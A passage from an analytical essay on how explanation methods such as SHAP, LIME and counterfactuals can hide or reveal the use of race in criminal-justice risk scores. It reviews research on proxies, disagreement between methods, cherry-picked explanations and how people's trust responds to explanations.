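Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent filling is correct in principle rather than a shortcut. They distinguish a fact about a person from the entry that goes into the program. Race and arrests may be related in the world, but the program's output depends only on the entries, and an analyst can change one entry without changing the others. To measure an entry's influence, they say, the analyst should set its value and let the other entries vary as they usually do.

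Their main example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, in data where the two inputs are always equal. Both are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. When both are 1, the model's output is 0.5 above its average, and the conditional method splits that difference equally, giving 0.25 to the input that the model ignores. A nonzero conditional value for race therefore does not show that a model uses race.

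Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models and found that interventional values came closer to the true contributions. But they defined the true contribution as an input's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is also the formula for the interventional value, so the experiment could hardly have favored conditional values. It does show that the two methods can give different results.

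Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. The researchers trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of value. They then set the inputs to the population average one at a time, starting from the top of each list. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because some of the inputs at the top of the conditional ranking mattered little to the model.

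A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, by contrast, cares more about the patients than about any one model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated set. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

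In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. They left body mass index out of the model but included it when they applied both explanation methods. Its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because it correlates with the other inputs. They point out that conditional values could therefore expose a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive characteristic its builder had excluded. They add that simpler checks, such as correlations, would also find the inputs that stand in for that characteristic.

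Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favor conditional values for risk management, because interventional values can be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated. In *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), Watson says that neither method is better in general, because each correctly answers a different question.

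In the invented model, changing the entry for race would not change the rating. The interventional value of 0 correctly reflects this, and a vendor accused of using race directly can fairly cite it. Knowing a person's race would still change what an observer expects the rating to be, and the conditional value of 0.075 reflects that. A critic can fairly cite this value to show that ratings and race are related, although the table of ratings shows it more clearly.

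Watson also discusses the choice of comparison group, which can matter as much as the choice of method. He notes that explaining a person's score by comparing her with people of similar age and income in effect sets the contributions of age and income to zero. Likewise, if a vendor compares each defendant only with defendants of the same race, race will contribute nothing under either method, even in a tool that adds 10 points for it.

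If race is not an input, as in the PSA, a standard SHAP or LIME report has no line for race. Readers learn nothing from its absence beyond what the vendor has already said about the inputs.

### Records that describe nobody

Independent filling separates race from arrests by scoring records that may not match any real person. Suppose a tool counts both prior arrests and prior convictions. To find the expected score for someone with four convictions, the software keeps the convictions and takes the number of arrests from people chosen at random, many of whom have none. The model then has to score a person with four convictions and no arrests. The training data probably contained no such record, so nothing in it kept the model's score for that record sensible, but the score still goes into the average.

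These answers can decide the whole explanation. Imagine a completely segregated city, with everyone in the north belonging to one racial group and everyone in the south to the other, in equal numbers. One model rates northerners high risk. Another rates members of the northern group high risk, wherever they live. The two models agree about every resident. For a northerner, though, interventional SHAP divides the 0.5 above the average like this:

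| | Neighborhood | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses neighborhood | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model that uses race | 0 | 0.5 |

The difference comes entirely from combinations of neighborhood and race that no resident has, such as a member of the southern group living in the north. Conditional SHAP uses only combinations that occur, and it gives neighborhood and race 0.25 each in both models.

Whether this is a strength of independent filling depends on the claim at issue. The method correctly identifies which model has race in its formula, which matters if the law forbids a particular input and would also matter if people began to move between neighborhoods. But the two models are equally harmful to this city's residents. A vendor could replace the model that uses race with the one that uses neighborhood and show the court a new explanation with a zero for race, without changing anyone's rating.

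### Direct use that gets a zero

A zero can occur even when the model uses race for the person being scored. Suppose a model gives the following scores, and a quarter of the population falls into each cell.

| | Prior arrest | No prior arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 10 |
| Group B | 60 | 40 |

Race and arrests are unrelated in this population, so the two kinds of Shapley value are the same. A member of Group A with a prior arrest scores 10 points more than a member of Group B with a prior arrest. If race comes first, it lowers the Group A member's expected score from the average of 45 to 40, because being in Group A greatly lowers the scores of people with no prior arrest. If race comes second, it raises the score from 65 to 70. These changes of minus 5 and plus 5 average to zero, so this person would read that race contributed nothing, even though being in Group A rather than Group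 B added 10 points to their score.

A defendant who has only his own explanation could not find the problem. An auditor who looked at more people's explanations would find it, because those explanations give race a value of minus 10 for members of Group A with no prior arrest.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It applies to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions.

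A model that scores people on age alone illustrates the proof. It gives a 40-year-old 50 points, and the average score is 30, so SHAP credits age with 20 points. Scores could be rising, falling or flat around age 40, and in each case the scores of much younger and much older people could keep the average at 30, which would leave the explanation unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a reader who has only an input's contribution cannot be sure of predicting better than chance how the model responds to a change in that input. For example, if a rule for reading SHAP values is guaranteed to flag at least 80 percent of models that respond to an input, it cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20 percent of models that ignore that input.

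The theorem applies only if the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in this way, as neural networks are, and the input is continuous or takes more than a few values. Age and number of arrests may qualify, but race recorded as yes or no does not. Even so, the four-cell example shows that a zero can mislead for that kind of input too. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and an ordinary model might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, none of them about criminal justice. They tested whether one could tell from the explanations if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better, but in other tests it did no better than guessing.

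They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, with ten inputs, a reliable answer takes roughly 20,000 queries. Checking whether a yes-or-no entry for race changes one person's score takes two queries.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it tells the reader something beyond the prediction itself, by ruling out some pattern of predictions that the model might otherwise have made on a random sample of cases. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, interventional SHAP values are not informative, whatever they turn out to be. They become informative if the reader also knows that the tree has only a few levels. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model can be any smooth function, but become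 informative if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Explanations therefore work best for the models that a person could most easily read without them, and a court would need to know something about a risk model's complexity before it could draw conclusions from an explanation.

LIME's accuracy can also differ between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which leaving out an input that affects the outcome widened the gap in the quality of LIME's explanations between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The effect was larger for neural networks than for linear models. Risk tools often lack relevant inputs, so a low LIME figure for race may deserve less trust in one group than in another.

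### Proxies that nobody suspects

If an explanation lists prior arrests, a lawyer who knows how police patrol the city can ask whether arrests are a proxy for race. It is less clear that an explanation can reveal a proxy nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models on medical and dog images to rely on an irrelevant signal. In one case, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the model learned to judge bone age from the tag.

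The explanations highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and explained an X-ray that contained it, but gave no clear sign of a problem when they explained X-rays without the tag, as someone who didn't know about it might. The methods also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag for models that ignored it. A blurred background was hard to detect from the explanations, even for someone looking for it.

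Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend various models for use. Participants who had received no warning about irrelevant signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods. Those who had received a warning conclusively rejected them only when using TCAV, which tests whether a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

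These results apply only partly to risk scores. The study did not test LIME or SHAP, and a list of named inputs is easier to read than a heat map over an X-ray. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

Even when inputs are named, a proxy for race may be hard to see if it combines several of them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex ones, which are sets of inputs. As an extreme example, suppose half of each racial group rents a home and half works nights. Everybody in Group A does exactly one of these things, while everybody in Group B does both or neither. Neither fact alone gives any information about race, but together they reveal it perfectly. A model that rates people high risk if they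 do exactly one would rate everybody in Group A high risk and nobody in Group B. For a renter in Group A who works days, SHAP would give 0.25 to housing and 0.25 to working hours. An analyst who then checked each input for a correlation with race would find none.

Real data are seldom this neat, but combinations of inputs do reveal protected attributes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender. It adds that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* offers a method for reducing how much an input reveals about a protected attribute, so developers can alter the input instead of deleting it or leaving it untouched. It also says that a model trained on inputs that reveal a protected attribute can arguably amount to disparate treatment, the legal term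 for direct discrimination. If courts accepted that argument, an explanation showing zero for race would not rule out direct discrimination.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a formal test for explanations that take the form of a rule. An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but applies only to real people who share the same value of that attribute. In the paper's example, the explanation for an applicant's result does not mention gender but applies only to men. This test would flag the models in the segregated city and in the example of renters and night workers. It would miss the model that rates people by prior arrests, because a third of the people with a prior arrest belong to Group B. A test that requires everyone to share the attribute will miss most proxies in risk assessment,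 where groups differ on average but overlap.

### Dividing up the disparity

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, apply Shapley's method to the gap between groups instead of to one person's score. In the example of prior arrests, the gap is 0.30, the difference between high-risk rates of 60 and 30 percent. Each input's part of the gap is its average contribution in Group A minus its average contribution in Group B. Arrests account for the whole 0.30 and race for none of it with independent filling, while each accounts for 0.15 with conditional filling. The two kinds of Shapley value therefore divide the gap differently, but the parts add up to 0.30 either way, so a vendor cannot make the disparity disappear by changing how the method divides it.

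Begley and colleagues demonstrated this on census data with a neural network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between the sexes in its average predictions was 0.193. They then trained the network further, penalizing it whenever changing a person's recorded sex changed its output. Afterwards sex had no influence on the output, so its share of the gap was zero. But the retrained network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98 percent of people, and the gap had fallen only to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and family relationship had risen, because the network now used them in place of sex. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this kind of shift "correlation laundering" and argues that fixing it requires an account of cause and effect as well as statistics.

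An ordinary explanation of the retrained network would correctly have given sex a value of zero, but it would not have included the 0.184.

The method can also divide a gap in error rates among a model's inputs. In principle, it could show how much of the 21-point difference in false positive rates in Broward County came from prior offenses and how much from age, but that would require running altered records through COMPAS, which outsiders cannot do. The results also would not show whether an input's share of the gap is acceptable. In the census example, marital status contributed more than any other input to the original network's accuracy and was also a major source of the gap.

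Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add statistical tests of whether an input contributes differently to the results of two groups. They also keep each group's contributions separate, because inputs that widen a gap by the same amount can do so in different ways. If income raises acceptance rates for both women and men but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises the rate for men and lowers it for women, reducing its role lowers men's rate and raises women's.

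On census income data, most of the methods tried for dividing up the gap indicated that age and weekly hours counted against women and that marital status counted against men. This is hard to reconcile with Begley and colleagues' finding that marital status was a major source of the gap between the sexes, although the studies used different methods and may both be right about what they measured. Neither set of figures can be used to predict what would happen if a developer removed marital status, because a retrained model may rely on other proxies, as the network did when sex was removed. To find out, the developer would have to remove the input, retrain the model and measure the gap again.

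## Conflicting explanations of the same prediction

Two methods of explaining the same person's risk score can disagree about whether race was one of the main reasons for it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such conflicts arise and how people settle them. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree.

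Almost all of them expected LIME and SHAP to give different numbers, because LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of a score. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted toward the denial under one method and against it under another.

### Measuring disagreement

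Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, four of which compare the inputs at the top of each list. Suppose one method lists prior offenses, race and age, all raising the score. Another lists prior offenses, age and length of jail stay, with only age lowering it. Feature agreement is the share of inputs that appear on both lists, which here is two of three. Rank agreement counts only shared inputs in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. All three are one in three here, because only prior offenses qualifies. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs, such as salary and credit score.

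The researchers then trained models on the records of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high or low risk. The seven inputs included race, sex, age, prior offenses and whether the person reoffended within two years, which nobody could have known when COMPAS produced the score. The study is therefore evidence about explanation methods, not about what COMPAS uses. The researchers explained each prediction with LIME, SHAP and four methods based on the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as an input changes.

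For the neural network, the methods agreed more about which five inputs mattered most than about their order or direction. But some of this agreement was guaranteed, because two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three. Random lists would share 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 0.71. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning one method's order was closer to the reverse of the other's than to a match.

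More computation would not have removed these conflicts. Because there were only seven inputs, the researchers could calculate SHAP values from all 128 combinations instead of a sample, and they gave LIME enough altered records for its results to stabilize.

The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs. They disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regressions. On news articles, where each word was an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of an image almost identically. How much the methods disagree about one model therefore does not reliably indicate how much they will disagree about another.

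### How a simple formula gets different explanations

Methods can disagree without either making a mistake, because they measure different things. Suppose a tool adds 6 points for belonging to Group A and 2 points for each prior arrest. Half the population belongs to Group A, and the average person has three prior arrests. A member of Group A with six arrests could receive any of these explanations:

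| Method | What it measures | Race | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points per unit of the input | 6 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | Points per unit times the person's value | 6 | 12 |
| SHAP | Points above or below the average | 3 | 6 |

If the person receives only the top reason, it will be race under the gradient method and arrests under the other two.

Gradient × Input also depends on how the tool records race. If the tool codes Group A as 1 and Group B as 0, the method assigns race a contribution of zero for everyone in Group B, because it multiplies the gradient by the person's recorded value. Reversing the codes and adjusting the formula to keep every score the same would move the zero to Group A.

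If the comparison group were 90 percent Group A, SHAP would give race 0.6 points instead of 3. A report that left out contributions smaller than 1 point would then omit race, although the tool still added 6 points for it. The choice between interventional and conditional values can also affect whether race appears. A reader who sees only the list of contributions cannot tell that someone made these choices.

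### How data scientists chose an explanation

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS-trained neural network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. When two explanations disagreed, participants could pick one or say that it depended. They picked SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7 percent.

About a third of their reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how new it was. Another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent concerned the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. None of these reasons involved checking an explanation against the model. Intuition is an especially poor test for discrimination, because someone who expects prior offenses to matter, but not race, will prefer an explanation that agrees. One participant did notice that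 Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favorite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. The study's headline finding is that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

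*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would let a developer control how much the methods disagree. This could help a court avoid an argument between experts, but agreement would not show whether the tool is fair. For example, two methods could both assign race a value of zero in the earlier model that uses only prior arrests, even though that model's ratings are unequal.

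### Choosing among counterfactuals

Whoever explains a prediction can also choose among many counterfactual explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten algorithms produced for one person in an Australian credit dataset, and they vary widely. This variety can help a developer look for errors, or help an applicant who receives several explanations choose the easiest change, but an applicant who receives only one explanation depends on whoever selected it.

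*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that explanations highlighting a few inputs give decision makers unchecked power. Such explanations include the "principal reasons" that US law has long required for some decisions, so the problem is older than machine learning.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, ask whether an outsider can detect selective choice. By their definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the provider's real criterion. In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the changes that would have got her the loan:

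| Change | Inputs changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that prefers the fewest changes should give her the explanation that mentions gender. If it wants to avoid mentioning gender, it can give her the other explanation and claim that it always chooses the one with the smallest distance, calculated after putting the inputs on a common scale. Both criteria are reasonable, so an auditor who hears only the lender's stated criterion has no obvious reason to object.

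Hinns and colleagues then imagined a provider who avoids any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status, and applied this policy to census income data. In one scenario, the provider shares the model, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that make a random search repeatable), and claims to choose the closest counterfactual. An auditor who reruns the procedure on ten people finds cases where the provider passed over a closer counterfactual.

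If the provider instead claims to choose the fewest changes, the same ten people show no mismatches, but the first 100 include eight. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would miss the policy about 43 percent of the time, and one who checked 50 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. A larger audit can therefore catch a provider who breaks the stated rule, but it cannot show that the provider disclosed every algorithm, seed and criterion it tried before settling on that rule.

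It is harder to detect that someone has chosen explanations selectively when the auditor lacks the seeds. The researchers made 100 comparisons between runs that could change any input and runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted runs produced explanations with fewer changes on average, and so scored better on a common measure of quality. Changing the algorithm made more difference than changing the seed. An auditor therefore could not tell from the quality of the explanations whether someone had been selective.

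People who have only the explanations can rarely prove anything, even if they pool the explanations. Hinns and colleagues describe an exception in which a provider claims to use a linear model, but the explanations imply that a higher income helps one gender and hurts the other. No linear formula in income and gender can do that, so the claim must be false. In general, one better explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out may require checking every possible explanation.

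They recommend that providers publish their full procedure, that policy limit the choice of seeds, and that regulators set common rules for each field. These rules would make an explanation easier to check, but they would not guarantee that it mentions gender whenever gender affects the prediction. A lender that honestly follows the smallest-distance rule would still give the woman in the example the explanation that omits gender. An auditor with access to the model could change only her gender and see whether the prediction changes, without knowing how the lender chose the explanation.

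People can also deliberately hide what a model bases its decisions on. In 2020, researchers showed that LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier that decided by race alone could leave out race. Hinns and colleagues discuss this study among several others on misleading explanations.

### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Even when nobody is being selective, explanations may be less accurate for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often an explanation's yes-or-no prediction matched the model's. The table gives their results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points.

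| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gap on the reoffending data, which covered 6,150 defendants, was much smaller than the gaps for income and the bar exam. The larger gaps show that LIME can serve some groups badly, but not that it does so for risk scores.

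SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions are defined to add up to the model's output. Contributions that add up can still divide the output incorrectly, as the misleading zero for race in the earlier four-cell example shows. SHAP also had gaps when the researchers restricted it to some of the inputs, and a short explanation for a judge might be restricted in the same way.

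These errors matter if someone uses a surrogate model to judge whether the original is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the disparity in the surrogate's predictions differs from the disparity in the model's by the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Suppose a model rates 600 of 1,000 people in Group A high risk and 300 of 1,000 in Group B. A surrogate changes 75 people's ratings in Group A from high to low and 75 in Group B from low to high. It therefore rates 52.5 percent of Group A and 37.5 percent of Group B high risk, which halves the gap from 30 points to 15. Reporting fidelity by group would not expose the problem, because the surrogate matches the model for 92.5 percent of the people in each group. An analyst would also have to report the direction of the errors.

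Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, examined other aspects of quality, including whether explanations stay similar when a person's record changes slightly. They compared men and women in German credit data and in student performance data, and racial groups in COMPAS data. Of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between groups, compared with about 8 that might be expected by chance.

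One of their tests adds small random changes to every input outside an explanation's top five. If the prediction moves a lot, the explanation has probably missed something important. On the COMPAS data, this movement differed significantly in size by race for four of the six methods when they explained a neural network, but for only one when they explained a logistic regression. SHAP had a difference in both cases. SHAP can therefore have no fidelity gap in Balagopalan and colleagues' test and still have one here, because this test checks whether it picked out the right inputs.

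Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that these gaps arise because other inputs carry information about a person's group. When they used only ten inputs with no measured connection to sex in the intensive-care data, the gaps in how often explanations matched the model's predictions fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, although a gap of up to 6.6 points remained on a measure based on ranking. They also retrained LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong, which reduced the gaps on three datasets but not on the reoffending data.

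Mhasawade and colleagues tested possible causes in simulations. Having few training examples from the disadvantaged group made little difference, and the gap between groups was at most 1.6 points. The gap reached 4.5 points when that group's training examples did not represent the people in the test data. It grew most when an input related differently to the outcome in each group. This could happen with risk scores if police patrol one group's neighborhoods more heavily, making a prior arrest there a weaker predictor of future behavior.

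In the most extreme simulation of this kind, the gap was 27.6 points for a neural network that did not receive group membership and 5.9 points for one that did. Removing race from a risk tool could therefore make LIME's explanations less equal. In real income data, however, the gap was smaller without sex as an input (6.7 points) than with it (7.8 points). The simulations alone are not enough to predict how removing race would affect a particular tool's explanations.

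### Models that a method cannot tell apart

Better explanation methods might reduce some of these problems, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from May 2026, argues that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that a process is fair. The survey judges fairness by whether people who are alike in every relevant respect receive similar explanations, whatever their group. If a fair model and an unfair one return the same output for every record the method submits, the method must explain them identically because it has the same information about both.

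In the segregated city, for example, conditional SHAP would give the same explanations for the model that uses race and the one that uses neighborhood. Interventional SHAP would give different explanations for these two, but it would not separate two models that differ only on records it never runs through them.

The argument is sound as long as some records remain untested, but the survey is wrong to apply it to every possible method. If a tool has ten yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can submit all 1,024 possible records. If changing the entry for race never changes the score, the tool does not use race directly, whatever its code looks like. With 40 such inputs, there are more than a trillion possible records, and the auditor can test only a sample.

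The survey's argument means that a sample cannot guarantee that the model is fair, but it can provide good evidence and reveal unfairness. Suppose an auditor draws 300 real records at random, changes only race in each, and finds that no score changes. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that changing race would affect fewer than 1 percent of such records. If any score does change, the auditor has proved that the model uses race directly.

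The survey also makes the causal argument that real data show each person with only one race, so the data alone cannot show what would have happened to the same person if they had been another race. This is a serious obstacle to learning whether someone would have had fewer arrests if they had been white, but it does not prevent anyone from changing the race entry in a computer program and running the program again.

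The argument also doesn't rule out a study of outcomes, because if two models' ratings matched for every person in a county, their false positive rates would match for each group there.

A published formula avoids the problem of untested records, because anyone can read how it treats all of them. But if a fair process also depends on why the designers chose each input, the complete formula is not enough to show fairness. Two agencies could publish identical points tables that both count neighborhood, one because it helped predict missed court dates and the other because it tracked race. Telling them apart would require records of how each agency designed its tool.

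## Experiments on how explanations change people's trust

An explanation that leaves out race does harm only if someone draws the wrong conclusion from it, so researchers have run experiments to see what people conclude. Some measure whether people feel a system is fair, some whether they notice it is biased, and some whether they treat groups more equally in their own decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

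### A bail model and three summaries of it

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that they expected people with legal training to reject, then tested whether a summary could make it acceptable. They had records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record listed 37 facts about the defendant and showed whether they had fled or committed a new crime.

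The participants were 47 law students. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity. Each student marked which of the 37 facts a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were clearly the top two to leave out. The top two to use were prior time in jail and prior failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built the opposite model, a short set of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored both jail time and missed court dates. It had separate rules for African American defendants, which labeled a man "risky" if he did not pay rent. For everyone else, the rules used prior felonies, prior convictions and whether a case was still active. The model correctly classified 83 percent of the defendants held back for testing.

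They also produced three summaries of the model, each a set of if-then rules that closely matched its predictions. Forty-one of the students took part in the main test, and each saw either the model's own rules or one of the summaries, chosen at random.

| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
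| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers described the rules to students as an explanation of a black box designed to help judges with bail decisions. They asked whether, based on this, the students would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it", and then asked why. Students had no time limit, and the researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

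Students who saw Summary 3 were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its actual rules. The percentages fit 8 students out of 9 and 1 out of 11, so the exact ratio means little; it would have been 4.9 if one more student had trusted the actual rules. Still, a difference this large between such small groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The results for Summaries 1 and 3 differed by only one or two students, too few to show that mentioning jail time and missed court dates increased trust. The students' written reasons are consistent with these results, since they mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

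Summary 3 and the model rate fewer than 2 percent of defendants differently, yet trust differed by about 80 percentage points. The students had good reason to object to separate rules for African Americans. But none of them had seen how often either set of rules wrongly rated people of each race as risky, so their answers could not have reflected it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about race directly instead of relying on a summary someone else had chosen.

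### Why a perfect match can leave race out

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a summary can match every one of a model's predictions and still mislead. Their example has one permitted input, x₁, and one prohibited input, x₂. Both are numbers that can be positive or negative, and for every real person they are equal. The model B and the summary E are:

B: high risk if x₂ ≥ 0

E: high risk if x₁ ≥ 0

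Someone whose two values are both 1.2 is high risk under both rules, and someone whose values are both −0.5 is low risk under both. The summary's error is the share of people for whom the two rules disagree. Since x₁ always equals x₂, the error is zero and fidelity is 100 percent, even though the model uses only the prohibited input and only the permitted one appears in the summary.

The model would rate a record with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 low risk, while the summary would rate it high risk. No real person has such a record, so a fidelity test on real people cannot reveal the difference, however many people it includes. The same problem arises in the segregated city described earlier, where neighborhood and race always went together.

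Real inputs rarely match so perfectly, and a second theorem covers approximate matches. It depends on three quantities:

- a is the error of the best possible summary of the model, with no limit on which inputs it names.
- r is the share of people for whom the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the prohibited inputs.
- s is the extra error that comes from allowing a summary of that alternative to name only acceptable inputs.

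The theorem states that some summary naming only acceptable inputs has an error of at most a + 2r + s. The proof treats disagreements like distances. If one model disagrees with a second about 2 percent of people, and the second disagrees with a third about 3 percent, the first and third can disagree about at most 5 percent. The best summary of the original model therefore has an error of at most a + r as a summary of the alternative. Restricting the inputs adds at most s, and comparing the result with the original model again adds another r. (The paper subtracts the two errors in the wrong order when it defines s, but the bound holds once they are switched.)

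If a and r are each 1 percent and s is 0.5 percent, the bound is 3.5 percent. A reader who accepts any summary with at least 95 percent fidelity would accept this one.

The theorems show that misleading summaries exist, but not that ordinary explanation software will produce them. Lakkaraju and Bastani had to require their summary to leave out race and gender. They also assume that people trust a model when its summary is accurate enough, names the inputs they want and omits the ones they object to. The students required less, since 70 percent trusted the model after seeing Summary 1, which named neither of the inputs they most wanted.

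### Rating a prediction as fair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used the Broward County data to study how explanations affect people's sense of fairness. They trained their own model to predict reoffending from race, age, seriousness of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile record. They trained a second version on data they had altered to reduce racial bias, which changed the coefficient for race from 0.177 to −0.036.

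They recruited 160 US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw predictions from one version of the model, with one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of every input
- the share of people in each category, such as each age group, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this person's record that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of people with identical or similar records

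Each worker rated how fairly the software had made six predictions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen two of the six from cases where changing the person's race could reverse the prediction. Workers rated these two as less fair than the others (p < 0.001), and the original model as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03). The difference in ratings between the two kinds of cases was larger when the explanations listed changes than when they listed weights (p = 0.02), because workers could read directly in the lists of changes that a different race would have led to a different prediction.

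Dodge and colleagues expected this advantage to be greatest for the original model. Their first test found no sign of this (p = 0.66). The effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for each worker's opinion about using race to predict crime, so the result needs to be replicated. A third of the workers considered using race fair or neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. Such people can learn from an explanation that race affected a prediction and still not consider the prediction unfair.

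A judge would also see explanations that name race much less often than the workers did. Changing race reversed the original model's prediction in only 23 test cases and left it the same in 992. A judge who read explanations based on this test as cases came in would see race named about once in 44 cases. If the judge rated the other 43 predictions as fair, those ratings would still be for a model that gives race the same weight in every case.

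The comparison with similar people tended to receive the lowest fairness ratings, although the evidence for this was marginal. One worker complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. Those figures are useful because they show how weak the prediction was, but a company that chose explanations to make its software seem fair would have a reason to avoid this kind.

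### Noticing bias and following it anyway

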